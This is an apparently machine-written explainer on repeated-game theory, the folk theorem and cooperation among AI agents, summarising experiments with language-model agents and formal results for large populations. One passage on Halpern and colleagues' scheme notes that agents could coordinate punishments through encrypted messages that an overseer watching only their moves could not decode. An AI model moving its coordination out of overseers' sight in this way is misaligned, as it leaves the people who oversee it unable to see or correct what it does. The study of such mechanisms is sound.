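Both teams found that it could help to remind agents to consider what would happen if everybody took more than a stated amount. With this reminder, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-8B all lasted twelve months in the replication, instead of one or two. Piatti and colleagues connect this to a theory of moral thinking in which people ask "what if everyone did that?". But the stated amount was the sustainable catch, so the reminder may have worked mainly because agents no longer had to calculate it.

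The wording of the problem also mattered. Curvo and colleagues replaced the lake with a shared house where agents have to remove trash, but kept the mathematics the same. Most of the models that had emptied the lake now lasted the year, and some discussed taking turns, which none had done when fishing. People are also sensitive to framing, as Zelmer found for positively worded public goods games, but few would empty a lake in a month and then manage an equivalent household without trouble.

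In mixed groups, talking helped if enough agents already showed restraint. Four DeepSeek-V3 agents persuaded one GPT-4o-mini agent to cut its catch after the first month, and the lake survived the year in every run. With two GPT-4o-mini agents it survived in one run out of three, and with three or more it never survived, because the first harvest came before the agents could talk.

Developers have since replaced the models that received these scores. Researchers still use the simulation to study other questions. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse* (2026), for example, examines whether agents can change their own rules as a commons collapses.

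### Contributing whatever the stakes

An agent that contributes may be responding to the incentives, or it may contribute regardless of them. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) distinguished these possibilities using a collective-risk game. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the total reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it doesn't, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with probability p.

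If all six contribute an equal share of 20, each keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each keeps 40 with probability 1 − p, or 40(1 − p) on average. The two are equal at p = 1/2. At a 10% risk, contributing nothing leaves each player with 36 on average, so the group should accept the risk, while at 90% it leaves only 4. Defecting is not dominant at high risk, since a player whose 20 units are needed to reach the target does better by contributing. But everyone would prefer that somebody else contributed, and a contribution is wasted if the group falls short and the catastrophe follows.

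In the original experiment, human groups reached the target in half of their games at 90% risk and in none at 10%. Huynh and colleagues tested five models, each in groups of six copies, at eleven levels of risk from 0 to 100%. Four of the models contributed about 20 units per player at every level above zero, and the fifth, Grok 4.20, usually contributed far more than its share. At zero risk, contributing lowers the contributor's payoff and helps nobody, but every model except GPT-5.6 Luna still contributed.

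| Model | Contribution at zero risk | The same, when told that only its own payoff matters | Games reaching the target, all risk levels | Average expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 98% | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 100% | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 70% | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 2% | 10.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 100% | 5.0 |

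The best possible average payoff is 25.5. At high risk, Gemini's groups did much better than the human groups because they always contributed exactly enough to reach the target. At low risk, they gave up almost half of what they could have kept. Strong risk aversion could explain why a model pays when the risk is 10%, but not why it pays when there is no risk.

Stating a goal changed how some models played, which suggests that the same payoff table does not guarantee the same incentives. Fehr and Gächter's students took home $34 on average, whereas a model receives nothing, and the standard prompt for the collective-risk game gave the player no explicit goal. It did state that the group "must" reach the target, which an agent could take as its task, but neutral wording made little difference. Three models contributed much less at zero risk, but only when told that nothing but their own payoff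 mattered. Even then, only GPT-5.6 Luna went from contributing little at low risk to contributing a full share at high risk. Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly answered correctly when asked separately which strategy had the higher payoff, but they then went on contributing as before.

A fixed habit works only if it fits the other agents' habits. Qwen3-235B typically contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, for a total of 18. If five Gemini agents contribute 20 units each and one Qwen agent contributes 18, the group reaches 118 units, 2 short of the 120-unit target, and all six can lose their savings. Groups with this mix met the target in only 11 of 30 games, while groups of six Gemini agents always met it.

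Huynh and colleagues also simulated agents copying whichever model earned more. When all six agents in a population were in one group, copying favoured Qwen, since the lowest contributor in a group always keeps the most. In a population of 30 with randomly mixed groups, it favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk. So when a group's success depends on reaching a target, copying the higher earner does not always spread the model that contributes least.

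### Variety among individuals

A population of AI agents can match people's average level of cooperation without having a similar mix of individual behaviour. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to repeat a large experiment in which people played a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in two networks, of 625 and 604 players. Players earned 10 for defecting against a neighbour who cooperated, 7 for cooperating with one, and 0 from a neighbour who defected, whatever they did themselves. Cooperation varied widely across the nine models they tried, all of which anyone can download and which included versions of Llama, DeepSeek, Qwen and SmolLM. For the main comparison they picked Llama 4 because its average was closest to the human one, so the similar averages are partly a result of that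 choice.

The table shows how often individuals cooperated, with the standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals differed) in brackets. Players averaged 4 neighbours in the regular network and had between 2 and 16 in the uneven network.

| Network | People | Llama 4 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Regular, fixed neighbours | 36.8% (17.0) | 29.1% (6.9) |
| Uneven, fixed neighbours | 40.5% (15.8) | 31.4% (14.8) |
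| Regular, new neighbours each round | 29.2% (20.9) | 23.8% (4.7) |
| Uneven, new neighbours each round | 32.2% (20.9) | 36.1% (8.9) |

Cooperation among the agents fell early and then levelled off, as it did among people. But the agents varied much less than people in three of the four cases, and they responded differently to what their neighbours had just done. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players that chose at random made some of the fluctuations more like those seen in people, but the agents still responded to their neighbours differently.

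A narrow spread matters most when agents also make the same choice at the same time. Suppose each of 100 agents uses a resource with probability 1/2. If they choose independently, between 40 and 60 of them will use it about 96% of the time. If they all act alike, either all 100 use it or none does. The average is 50 in both cases, but a resource with room for 60 is rarely overcrowded when agents choose independently and is overcrowded half the time when they act alike. *Crowded at the Frontier* (2026) makes a similar distinction for a game in which agents do best on the less crowded of two sides. Its two benchmarks are agents that all react alike to the same signal, and agents that divide themselves between the sides as well as the game allows.

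Agents built on the same model can make very similar choices even when they have many options. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents that started work on a computer game at the same time. Eighteen of them gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop".

Anthropic also had agents manage job queues for a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, the agents wrote programs that asked for a place 30 times per second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, about one per 20,500 requests. Anthropic names neither the model nor the number of agents, and reports no human comparison. The incentive resembles the one on the shared server, since each agent improves its own chances by asking more often, but together they clog the system. People who keep reloading a ticket website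 face much the same incentive, but they can't send requests as quickly by hand.

Anthropic presents the flood of requests as a danger of agents acting alike. Similarity may have made the flood more sudden, but if asking more often always helps the agent that asks, self-interested agents running on different models would end up flooding the queue too. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on rules, much as the fishers of Alanya did, although it expects the result to depend on the agents' prompts and on how inclined the underlying model is to collaborate.

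## What does the folk theorem prove, and what does it leave open?

The folk theorem proves that patient players can sustain cooperation in equilibrium if they keep meeting and can see what the others did. It doesn't show that they will, because permanent defection is also an equilibrium, and so are many arrangements that heavily favour one player. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation unravels if everyone knows which round is the last. In some games with three or more players, there is probably no fast way to compute an equilibrium.

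### The exact statement

The theorem concerns a basic game that the same players repeat without end. The basic game has n players, a finite list of actions for each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. The running example is still the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0. The theorem uses three definitions:

- A player's discounted average payoff is (1 − δ)(u₁ + δu₂ + δ²u₃ + ...), where u₁, u₂ and so on are its payoffs in successive rounds. Multiplying by 1 − δ puts the total back on the scale of one round, so a player who gets 2 in every round averages 2.
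- A list of payoffs, one for each player, is feasible if the players can produce it by mixing combinations of actions in some proportion. Cooperating together half the time and defecting together half the time gives 1.5 each.
- A player's minmax payoff, as before, is the lowest to which the others can hold it, which is 1 in the prisoner's dilemma. If players choose at random, it is an expected payoff.

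Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) give this version of the theorem in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*. If feasible payoffs v₁, ..., vₙ give every player more than its minmax payoff, then for every discount factor δ below 1 but close enough to it, the repeated game has a Nash equilibrium in which the players' average payoffs are exactly v₁, ..., vₙ.

Under the theorem's assumptions, players observe all past actions and share a public random signal, such as a coin toss, which they use to choose the next combination of actions. Without a signal, they can alternate between combinations and come close to the intended average payoffs.

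The theorem holds because the players can agree on a plan and hold anyone who departs from it to the minmax payoff forever. A player who departs makes a limited gain once but takes a loss in every later round. The total loss grows without limit as δ approaches 1, so it outweighs the gain when δ is close enough to 1. Conversely, no equilibrium can give a player less than its minmax payoff, because the player could do better by choosing its best response in each round.

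If we plot the sustainable payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma with one player's payoff on each axis, they fill a four-sided region with corners at (1, 1), (2.5, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 2.5), excluding the two sides where a player gets exactly 1. One player can therefore average almost 2.5 while the other averages barely more than the 1 they would get under permanent defection.

### Proof for the prisoner's dilemma

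If the other player follows grim trigger, a player who always cooperates gets 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + ..., which equals 2/(1 − δ).

Now take any strategy that defects at some point, and look at the first round in which it does so. The payoffs before that round are the same as under steady cooperation. In that round the defector gets 3. From the next round on the other player always defects, so the defector can do no better than to keep defecting as well, for 1 per round. Those later rounds are worth δ/(1 − δ) in total. Cooperating is therefore at least as good as defecting when

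2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, so δ must be at least 1/2. The comparison is the same in every round, so a player can't gain by waiting to defect.

For other payoffs, let T be what a lone defector gets, R what each player gets from mutual cooperation, and P what each gets from mutual defection. The same steps lead to

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The numerator is the gain from one defection. The denominator is that gain plus R − P, the loss in each later round. On the shared server in the first section, each of the five agents gets 4 teraflops if all show restraint and 2 if all overuse it. An agent that alone asks for too much gets about 5.6, so the threshold is about 0.44.

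No other strategy can sustain steady cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma at a lower δ, since grim trigger already holds a defector to the minmax payoff. Fudenberg and Maskin point out that in a prisoner's dilemma with the same threshold of 1/2, permanent defection is the only equilibrium below the threshold, and many others appear as soon as δ reaches it.

An AI agent's δ depends on how people deploy it, because software doesn't inherently discount the future. If an agent weights the next round at 0.95 of the current one but has a 50% chance of meeting the same partner again, its δ is 0.475, slightly too low. An agent instructed to maximise its points in the current round has a δ of 0, however long the relationship lasts.

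### Credible threats

A Nash equilibrium can depend on threats that nobody would want to carry out. For example, when two tit-for-tat players have δ = 0.9, neither gains by defecting first, so their strategies form a Nash equilibrium. If one defects anyway, tit-for-tat requires the victim to retaliate, and the two then take turns punishing each other. The victim gets 3, 0, 3, 0 and so on, for a discounted total of about 15.8. It would get 2 every round, for a total of 20, if it kept cooperating instead, so a defector who understands this can expect the victim to do so.

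A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out such threats by requiring the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium after every possible history, including those that would never occur if the players followed their strategies. The University of Helsinki's *Repeated games* (2005) describes a simple test, which is to check, after each possible history, whether a player could gain by changing its action once and then returning to its strategy. Grim trigger passes if each player defects after any defection, including its own. It fails if a player who has defected is supposed to go back to cooperating, because the other player is about to defect forever and the first player would do better to defect too.

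Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, generalised this kind of threat. If any player departs from the plan, the players switch permanently to a Nash equilibrium of the basic game. The threat is credible because no player can gain by departing alone from that equilibrium. It can support any feasible payoffs that are better for every player than that equilibrium. Friedman stated the result for Nash equilibria, but Fudenberg and Maskin observe that the strategies are also subgame perfect.

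In the prisoner's dilemma this already covers everything the folk theorem allows, since the one-shot equilibrium and the minmax payoff are both 1. In other games, the others can hold a player well below what it gets in the one-shot equilibrium. Fudenberg and Maskin discuss a game with these payoffs, where the names of the actions are added here:

| | Other builds | Other wrecks |
|---|---|---|
| **Build** | 1, 1 | 0, −2 |
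| **Wreck** | −2, 0 | −1, −1 |

Building is dominant, so two players who meet once both build and get 1 each. According to the folk theorem, patient players can also sustain a lower average, such as 0.5 each, by building in three quarters of the rounds and wrecking in the rest. Going back to the one-shot equilibrium would not punish a player who deviates from this pattern, because it gives that player 1 per round. The other player can punish the deviation by wrecking, which holds the deviator to 0.

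But punishing hurts the punisher. A player who wrecks alone gets −2, while the victim builds and gets 0. A player will therefore punish only if refusing would bring a worse punishment, and whoever carries out that punishment must face a worse one still for refusing. Robert Aumann, Lloyd Shapley and Ariel Rubinstein had shown that such a sequence works if players don't discount the future. With discounting it can break down, because payoffs in distant rounds count for too little to keep making the punishments more severe.

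In Fudenberg and Maskin's solution for two players, any departure from the plan makes both players wreck for a fixed number of rounds before returning to the plan. Any departure during the punishment restarts it. With δ = 0.9 and an average payoff of 0.5, one round of punishment is enough. A player who wrecks when required gets −1 now and 0.5 per round afterwards, for a discounted total of 3.5. If it builds instead, it gets 0 now but faces the punishment round next, so its total is 0.9 × 3.5, or 3.15. It therefore complies both in the plan and in the punishment.

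### Three or more players

Punishing everyone at once doesn't always work in larger groups, and the subgame-perfect version of the theorem is false for some games. In Fudenberg and Maskin's counterexample, three players each choose one of two actions. Each player gets 1 if all three choices match and 0 otherwise. Two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing different actions, so the minmax payoff is 0. But no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the players an average payoff below 1/4, however patient they are.

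Let a be the lowest average payoff in any such equilibrium. In every round, at least two of the three players choose the same action with a probability of at least 1/2 each. The remaining player can choose that action too, matching both of them with a probability of at least 1/4, and will then average at least a in the rounds that follow. This gives a ≥ (1 − δ)/4 + δa, and so a ≥ 1/4.

The theorem fails here because the players always get the same payoff. They can't punish one without punishing all, and they can't reward those who carry out a punishment. Fudenberg and Maskin therefore add a condition, that the set of feasible payoffs above the minmax level has as many dimensions as there are players. Roughly, it must be possible to change each player's payoff separately. If it is, the players can use a plan with three phases:

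1. They play the intended actions until one player departs from them.
2. The others hold that player to its minmax payoff for long enough to cancel its gain.
3. They move permanently to an arrangement that includes a small bonus for those who did the punishing.

A player who refuses to punish becomes the next target and loses its bonus, so the threat of punishment is credible even when carrying it out reduces the punisher's immediate payoff.

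A team of AI agents that share one score violates the condition. This is harmless in the matching game because the outcomes that can't be sustained in equilibrium are the bad ones. All three agents can still choose the same action in equilibrium, without threats.

### Possible outcomes and likely ones

The folk theorem leaves open whether patient agents will cooperate. Both players defecting in every round, whatever has happened before, is an equilibrium at every discount factor δ, as Northwestern University's *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* notes. If the other player will defect regardless, a player who cooperates only loses a point. More patience adds new equilibria without removing this one.

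The equilibria also include very unequal ones. In the running prisoner's dilemma, cooperating lowers a player's payoff in the current round by 1, whatever the other player does. If players follow a public signal and punish with permanent defection, a player with an average payoff of v has no reason to defect as long as δ is at least 1/v. This threshold is higher for the player with the lower average payoff, so that player is harder to deter from defecting.

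| Both cooperate | Only the first player cooperates | Both defect | Average payoffs | Lowest δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 2, 2 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 40% | 0% | 1.2, 2.4 | 0.83 |
| 10% | 0% | 90% | 1.1, 1.1 | 0.91 |
| 52% | 48% | 0% | 1.04, 2.48 | 0.96 |
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 1, 1 | any |

At δ = 0.97, all five rows are equilibria. In the fourth, the first player lets the other exploit it in almost half of the rounds, because refusing would trigger permanent defection and leave it with a payoff of 1 instead of 1.04. The outcome can be worse in the building game, where players who would both have built in a single meeting can get stuck at an average payoff close to 0 when they meet repeatedly.

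So the theorem rules out very little. If two patient agents cooperate, take turns exploiting each other or defect throughout, each pattern could be equilibrium play. Predicting which will occur takes further information, such as how the agents learn or what their designers wrote into them. Having many equilibria is also a practical problem. If one agent expects the first row and the other expects the second, whichever first sees a "violation" starts defecting forever, and both end up with a payoff of 1. Which cooperative outcome agents should settle on depends partly on how compatible their goals are.

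### A known last round

When both players know which round is the last, cooperation unravels backwards from that round, as described in the first section. This happens however patient the players are, and whether the contract lasts ten rounds or a million.

Cooperation can't be sustained in a finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma because the one-shot game has only one Nash equilibrium. MIT OpenCourseWare gives the general result that if the basic game has a single equilibrium, the only subgame-perfect outcome of any finite repetition is to play that equilibrium in every round. With several equilibria, players can use a good one as a reward and a bad one as a punishment. Suppose we add a third action to the prisoner's dilemma, sabotage, which leaves both players with −1 whatever the other does. Mutual sabotage is then an equilibrium, because a player can't improve on −1 while the other is sabotaging.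 In a two-round game, the players can agree to cooperate first and then defect, but to sabotage in the second round if anyone defected in the first. Keeping to the agreement yields 2 + 1 = 3, while defecting in the first round yields 3 − 1 = 2.

A small doubt about whether the other player is rational can restore cooperation even without extra actions. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, suppose that one player believes there is a small probability q that the other can only play tit-for-tat. If the other player is in fact rational, its first unprovoked defection reveals this, and both then defect to the end. While many rounds remain, the rational player would lose more from that than it would gain by defecting, so it imitates tit-for-tat. The doubting player then has good reason to cooperate too.

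With the running payoffs, by their bound, the rational player imitates tit-for-tat for certain whenever more than 8/q + 2 rounds remain. This threshold is 82 rounds if q is 10% and 802 if q is 1%, whatever the game's total length. In a game of 10,000 rounds with q at 10%, nobody defects until the last 83 rounds in any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on. Kreps and colleagues note that these bounds are loose, so defection could start considerably later.

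The doubt can be indirect. Cooperation survives even if the second player knows that the first is rational, as long as the first isn't sure that the second knows this. The backward-induction argument needs the players' rationality to be common knowledge, meaning that both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. Andreoni and Miller tested the model on people in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and concluded that it predicts behaviour well.

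Not every kind of doubt supports cooperation, though. A chance that the other player cooperates unconditionally gives nobody a reason to cooperate, because such a player never retaliates. The language models in the previous section that contributed at every level of risk may be closer to this type than to tit-for-tat. Doubt also brings back the problem of too many equilibria. Fudenberg and Maskin proved that in two-player games, a suitably chosen "crazy" type of opponent can support approximately any payoffs that the infinite game allows, even if the probability of facing that type is arbitrarily small.

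Uncertainty about the length of the game works in a similar way. According to *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma When the Number of Stages*, players can cooperate even if the number of rounds is almost common knowledge. Limited memory can help too, since a program with too few internal states to count the rounds can't tell which one is last. *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs* (2026) traces this result to Abraham Neyman's work in 1985. It also describes models in which each state a player uses lowers its payoff, and some of these eliminate cooperation. A player can raise its payoff by deleting the instructions for a punishment it never has to carry out, but then it can no longer threaten that punishment.

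A fixed, announced end date is therefore risky when AI agents are selfish and reason well. Designers can avoid the problem by ending each relationship at random, with a small probability after every round.

### Can agents compute an equilibrium?

An equilibrium is of little use to software that can't find it. For two players, Littman and Stone (2005), in *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Games*, showed that finding one is easy when players care about their long-run average payoff without discounting. "Polynomial time" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the game. Andersen and Conitzer (2013), in *Fast Equilibrium Computation for Infinitely Repeated Games*, describe the method:

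1. For each player, compute the strategy with which the other can hold it to its minmax payoff. With two players this is a standard optimisation problem (a linear program).
2. Find a mixture of outcomes that gives both players at least their minmax payoffs.
3. Play those outcomes in the right proportions, and punish any departure forever with the strategies from the first step.

This is easier than finding an equilibrium of a two-player game played once. That problem is among the hardest in a class called PPAD, and computer scientists know of no fast general method for solving it and doubt that one exists. Repetition helps because the players' actions no longer need to be best responses to each other in every round. Two software agents that know the full payoff table could therefore compute a cooperative equilibrium, where one exists, before they start playing. They would still have to pick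 the same one, which is easy for copies of a single program but harder for agents from rival companies.

The method fails with three players, as Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2007) showed in *The Myth of the Folk Theorem*. The first obstacle is computing the punishment. They construct a game in which two punishers each name a point in a network and one of three colours. The victim wins if it guesses a point that either of them named, or if their answers clash, for example by giving two linked points the same colour. In a network of n points, the punishers can hold the victim's chance of winning to 1/n if the network can be coloured without clashes, but otherwise the victim does better. Computing the minmax payoff would therefore reveal whether such a colouring exists, which is a famously hard problem.

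Finding an equilibrium without computing the worst punishment is no easier in general. To show this, Borgs and colleagues take any two-player game and add a third player, the "kibitzer", who names one of the two and suggests a different action. The named player pays the kibitzer whatever it would have gained by switching, or receives from the kibitzer whatever it would have lost. The payments always add up to zero, and each of the three players can guarantee itself zero. If the original two ever failed to play a one-shot equilibrium of their own game, the kibitzer could profit. So in every equilibrium of the repeated game they play a one-shot equilibrium in each round, and anyone who could solve the repeated three-player game quickly could also solve the one-shot two-player game quickly.

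Unless PPAD problems can be solved efficiently, no efficient learning rule can be a best response to itself in every repeated game with three or more players. So for any efficient rule, there is at least one such game in which a player would gain by switching to another rule while everyone else keeps using the original.

These results concern the worst case, and ordinary collective-action dilemmas are much simpler than a game with a kibitzer. In the public goods game, keeping one's unit is dominant, so the minmax payoff is obvious, and grim trigger takes one line to write down. Borgs and colleagues show that approximate equilibria are easy to find when there are few actions and a player's payoff depends only on how many others choose each action. Their result rules out a fast routine that works for every game an agent might meet.

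Even in complicated games, the worst possible punishment is often unnecessary. Andersen and Conitzer's algorithm has the punishers choose with equal probability among a few randomly selected actions, then looks for an outcome that every player prefers to being punished. If all payoffs are random numbers between 0 and 1, a punished player gets a little over 1/2. A given outcome beats 1/2 for both players in a two-player game about a quarter of the time, and for all three in a three-player game about an eighth, so the search usually ends quickly. The algorithm does badly in games of pure conflict, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Among two-player games, it was faster than linear programming in the traveller's dilemma and slower in several games of price and quantity competition.

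Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, accept the hardness proof but dispute its implications. They argue that if we care about fast computation because real players have limited computing power, we should also ignore departures that no such player could work out. They also give the players memory and assume that secure public-key encryption exists, which lets anyone encrypt a message that only the intended receiver can decode. Under these assumptions, an approximate equilibrium can be found in polynomial time for any fixed number of players.

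In Halpern and colleagues' construction, players follow a fixed sequence of actions until someone departs from it. The others then announce encryption keys through their moves in the game, with some actions standing for 0 and the rest for 1. One of them sends the others a secret random number, from which they all generate the same random-looking sequence and use it to coordinate the punishment. The offender sees every move but can't predict the next one. This removes the first obstacle, because the best punishment is easy to compute once the punishers can coordinate in secret. To make the threats credible, Halpern and colleagues limit the length of the punishment and have the players change their keys regularly.

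This scheme is more realistic for software than for people, since programs can easily encrypt messages and keep long records. But every agent has to run it, and the proof gives no reason to think that separately developed agents would adopt it on their own. An overseer who sees only the moves couldn't decode the messages.

Some settings avoid the difficulty without encryption. *On The Equilibria of Alternating Move Games* (2009) reports that approximate equilibria can be computed efficiently for any number of players if they move in turn instead of simultaneously, as agents do in many negotiations. All these methods also require known payoffs. Andersen and Conitzer remark that nobody could write down all the payoffs of real life, let alone compute the best punishments, yet people get by.

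## Does the theorem hold for large populations of agents?

The theorem holds for any number of agents, but its conditions are harder to meet in a large population. If every agent sees exactly what every other agent did, a thousand agents need only slightly more patience than ten to sustain cooperation. Once agents make occasional mistakes, the threat to end cooperation for everyone stops working in a large group, so the group needs information about individual members and penalties aimed at them. A population of AI agents may also contain far fewer independent decision-makers than agents, if all the agents run on a handful of models.

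### Group size without mistakes

Take the linear public goods game again, and suppose that each contributed unit yields r units in total, which the n agents share equally, so that m = r/n. If all contribute, each gets r. An agent that alone keeps its unit gets 1 + r(n − 1)/n, and if nobody contributes, each gets 1. With these payoffs, the condition for grim trigger from the previous section, δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), becomes

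δ ≥ (n − r)/(r(n − 1)).

As n grows, the right-hand side approaches 1/r. If the good doesn't have to be divided, m stays fixed and the condition is δ ≥ (1 − m)/(m(n − 1)), whose right-hand side approaches zero. The table gives the lowest sufficient δ in both cases.

| Number of agents | Each unit yields 1.5, shared equally | Each unit yields 0.5 to every agent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.11 |
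| 100 | 0.66 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.67 | 0.001 |

In the last column, a defector in a large group risks losing the benefit of hundreds of contributions to save a single contribution. *The effect of group size on public good provision* (Pecorino, 1999) found the same tendency in a model that held the level of provision fixed. More generally, *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) points out that the required patience depends on what a player gains by defecting and what it loses afterwards, neither of which has to change with the number of players. The paper adds that perfect monitoring, already a strong assumption for a small group, is an extreme one for a large group.

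Cooperation can be harder to sustain in large groups even when the threshold stays the same. Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, had people play repeated dilemmas in groups of two, three, four, six and nine, with payoffs that kept the minimum δ identical for every group size. Cooperation still fell as groups grew, which they attribute to uncertainty about what the others will do. Under grim trigger, for example, an agent that is 95% sure each other member will cooperate can be 66% sure that all eight others in a group of nine will, but less than 1% sure that all 99 others in a group of a hundred will. Agents that know they all run the same program might be less uncertain about each other.

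### Mistakes and group-wide punishment

Suppose that an agent that tries to contribute fails 1% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n agents fails in a given round is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 2% for two agents and 63% for a hundred. Under grim trigger, the first failure ends cooperation permanently. Two agents can expect that failure after about 50 rounds, and a hundred agents can expect it in the first or second round.

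The threat of ending cooperation also becomes too weak to deter defection in large groups. With r = 1.5 and a hundred agents, an agent gains about 0.98 by deliberately keeping its unit. Even if it is almost perfectly patient, it loses only about 0.29 in later rounds, because an accident would probably have ended cooperation soon anyway. By the same calculation, grim trigger fails in any group of more than 41 agents, however patient they are.

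A more tolerant group could stop cooperating only when four or more of the hundred contributions are missing in one round. Accidents alone would cause that in about 2% of rounds, and the threat would work if δ were at least 0.988, compared with 0.66 without mistakes. But this approach doesn't scale. Among a thousand agents, about ten contributions are missing in an ordinary round, and the group would have to tolerate almost thirty for the threat to work at all. A single agent's choice would then almost never decide whether the group reached its limit, so deterring defection would require a δ so close to 1 that the game lasted more than a hundred million rounds on average.

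Individual penalties avoid this problem. Suppose a platform inspects ten of the thousand agents at random each round and permanently withholds the shared benefits from any agent it catches not contributing. Each agent has a 1% chance of being inspected per round, but the penalty applies only to the agent caught, so other agents' accidents don't reduce what it has to lose. A δ of about 0.995 is enough, which corresponds to a game of about 200 rounds.

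### How much monitoring a large group needs

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, prove general limits of this kind. They assume that each player's action produces a random individual outcome, independently across players, and that all players then observe a public signal that depends on those outcomes. They measure the signal by its channel capacity, C, the most information it can carry on average about the whole list of outcomes. A signal with two possible values carries at most one bit, however large the group. Dividing C by the number of players, N, gives the information available per player.

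Their impossibility theorem concerns the gain that players pass up by not choosing whatever pays most in the current round. In every Nash equilibrium, the average of this gain over all players is at most a constant times

√(δ/(1 − δ) × C/N),

where the constant depends on the range of payoffs and the amount of randomness. In a large public goods game with a shared return, an agent passes up nearly one unit by contributing, so this is roughly a limit on the share of agents that contribute. If the population grows a hundredfold while δ and the signal stay the same, the limit falls to a tenth. When (1 − δ)N/C is very large, hardly anybody cooperates in any equilibrium.

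How restrictive this limit is depends on what the signal records. A market price, a team's output or the remaining stock of fish is a single total, and its capacity doesn't grow with the number of contributors. Separate ratings for each seller, or a log of each agent's catch, add information with every new member. A central operator can't avoid the limit by keeping the signal to itself, because the theorem also applies when only a mediator sees the signal and privately tells each player what to do.

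The converse nearly holds. If the monitoring system reveals each player's outcome with probability C/N, as in random inspections, a folk theorem holds once (1 − δ)N log(N)/C is small enough. The two results therefore differ only by a factor of log N, which is about 7 for a thousand agents and 14 for a million.

The limits are much stricter if rewards and punishments have to move everyone's payoffs together. Cooperation then requires 1/(1 − δ) to grow almost exponentially with the size of the group, even if the players can observe every outcome perfectly. Sugaya and Wolitzky connect this to David Hume's remark that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow but a thousand cannot. Each of the two knows that failing to do their part means "the abandoning of the whole project". Large groups that do cooperate tend to punish individual members instead. For example, Quebec's federation of maple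 syrup producers, which has more than 7,000 members, monitors each member's sales and can search the premises of those who break its rules, impound their syrup and fine them.

The theorem allows cooperation that depends on only a few members. If one seller chooses the quality of a product and thousands of buyers decide whether to buy it, only the seller is tempted to cheat, so monitoring the seller is enough.

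The assumption of independent mistakes is doubtful for AI agents that run on the same model. If players err together in groups of size K, C in the formula becomes K × C, and if the whole population errs together, the limit no longer falls as the population grows. When each of a hundred copies fails independently in 1% of rounds, at least one fails in 63% of rounds. But copies that all misread the same instruction might fail together in only 1% of rounds, so a single missing contribution would look deliberate. Sugaya and Wolitzky leave open how far their results hold when the randomness is only partly independent, as it probably is in populations built on several models.

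### Strangers who meet at random

Many agents deal with one partner after another instead of contributing to a shared pool, and each sees only what its own partner did. An agent that cheats may never meet the same partner again, so using tit-for-tat or grim trigger against individual partners is of little use. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed that such a community can still sustain cooperation, even if each member knows only its own experience.

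The method is a contagion strategy, in which everyone cooperates at first, but any player who meets a defector defects against all later partners. One defection produces two defectors in the next round, then about four, then about eight, until the whole community has stopped cooperating. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the first defector earns about 1 more per round than by cooperating while most others still cooperate, and about 1 less once most have switched. In a population of a thousand, half have switched after about ten rounds, so by a rough calculation the threat deters defection if δ is at least 0.93. For a million players, δ must be at least about 0.965.

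But the threat isn't always credible. A player who meets the first defector may prefer to keep cooperating for a while, since defecting too would speed up the collapse. According to lecture slides from Northwestern University (2023), making Kandori's version credible in a large population requires an implausibly large loss from cooperating with a defector. *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (Ellison, 1994) solved this by making the contagion milder. For instance, a public random signal can restart cooperation from time to time, so that a collapse hurts players just enough to deter them from starting one. Once several others are defecting, a player has less cooperation left to protect and does better by joining in. Restarting also makes cooperation robust to a small rate of accidental defections.

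Wolitzky considers these results too optimistic for large societies. Ellison's robustness result takes a population of fixed size and lets mistakes become rare, so it doesn't cover a population that grows while the error rate stays the same. Players who always defect are a more serious problem. Suppose each agent independently has a 1% chance of being faulty in this way. In a population of a thousand, the chance of exactly ten faulty agents is 12.6%, and the chance of exactly eleven is 11.4%. If a working agent defects in every round, the population behaves as if it had one more faulty member. Because ten and eleven faulty agents are almost equally likely, this hardly changes how much cooperation the agent can expect from others, but it gains something in every round by defecting. In a large enough population, working agents therefore almost always defect too in every equilibrium, whatever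 the value of δ.

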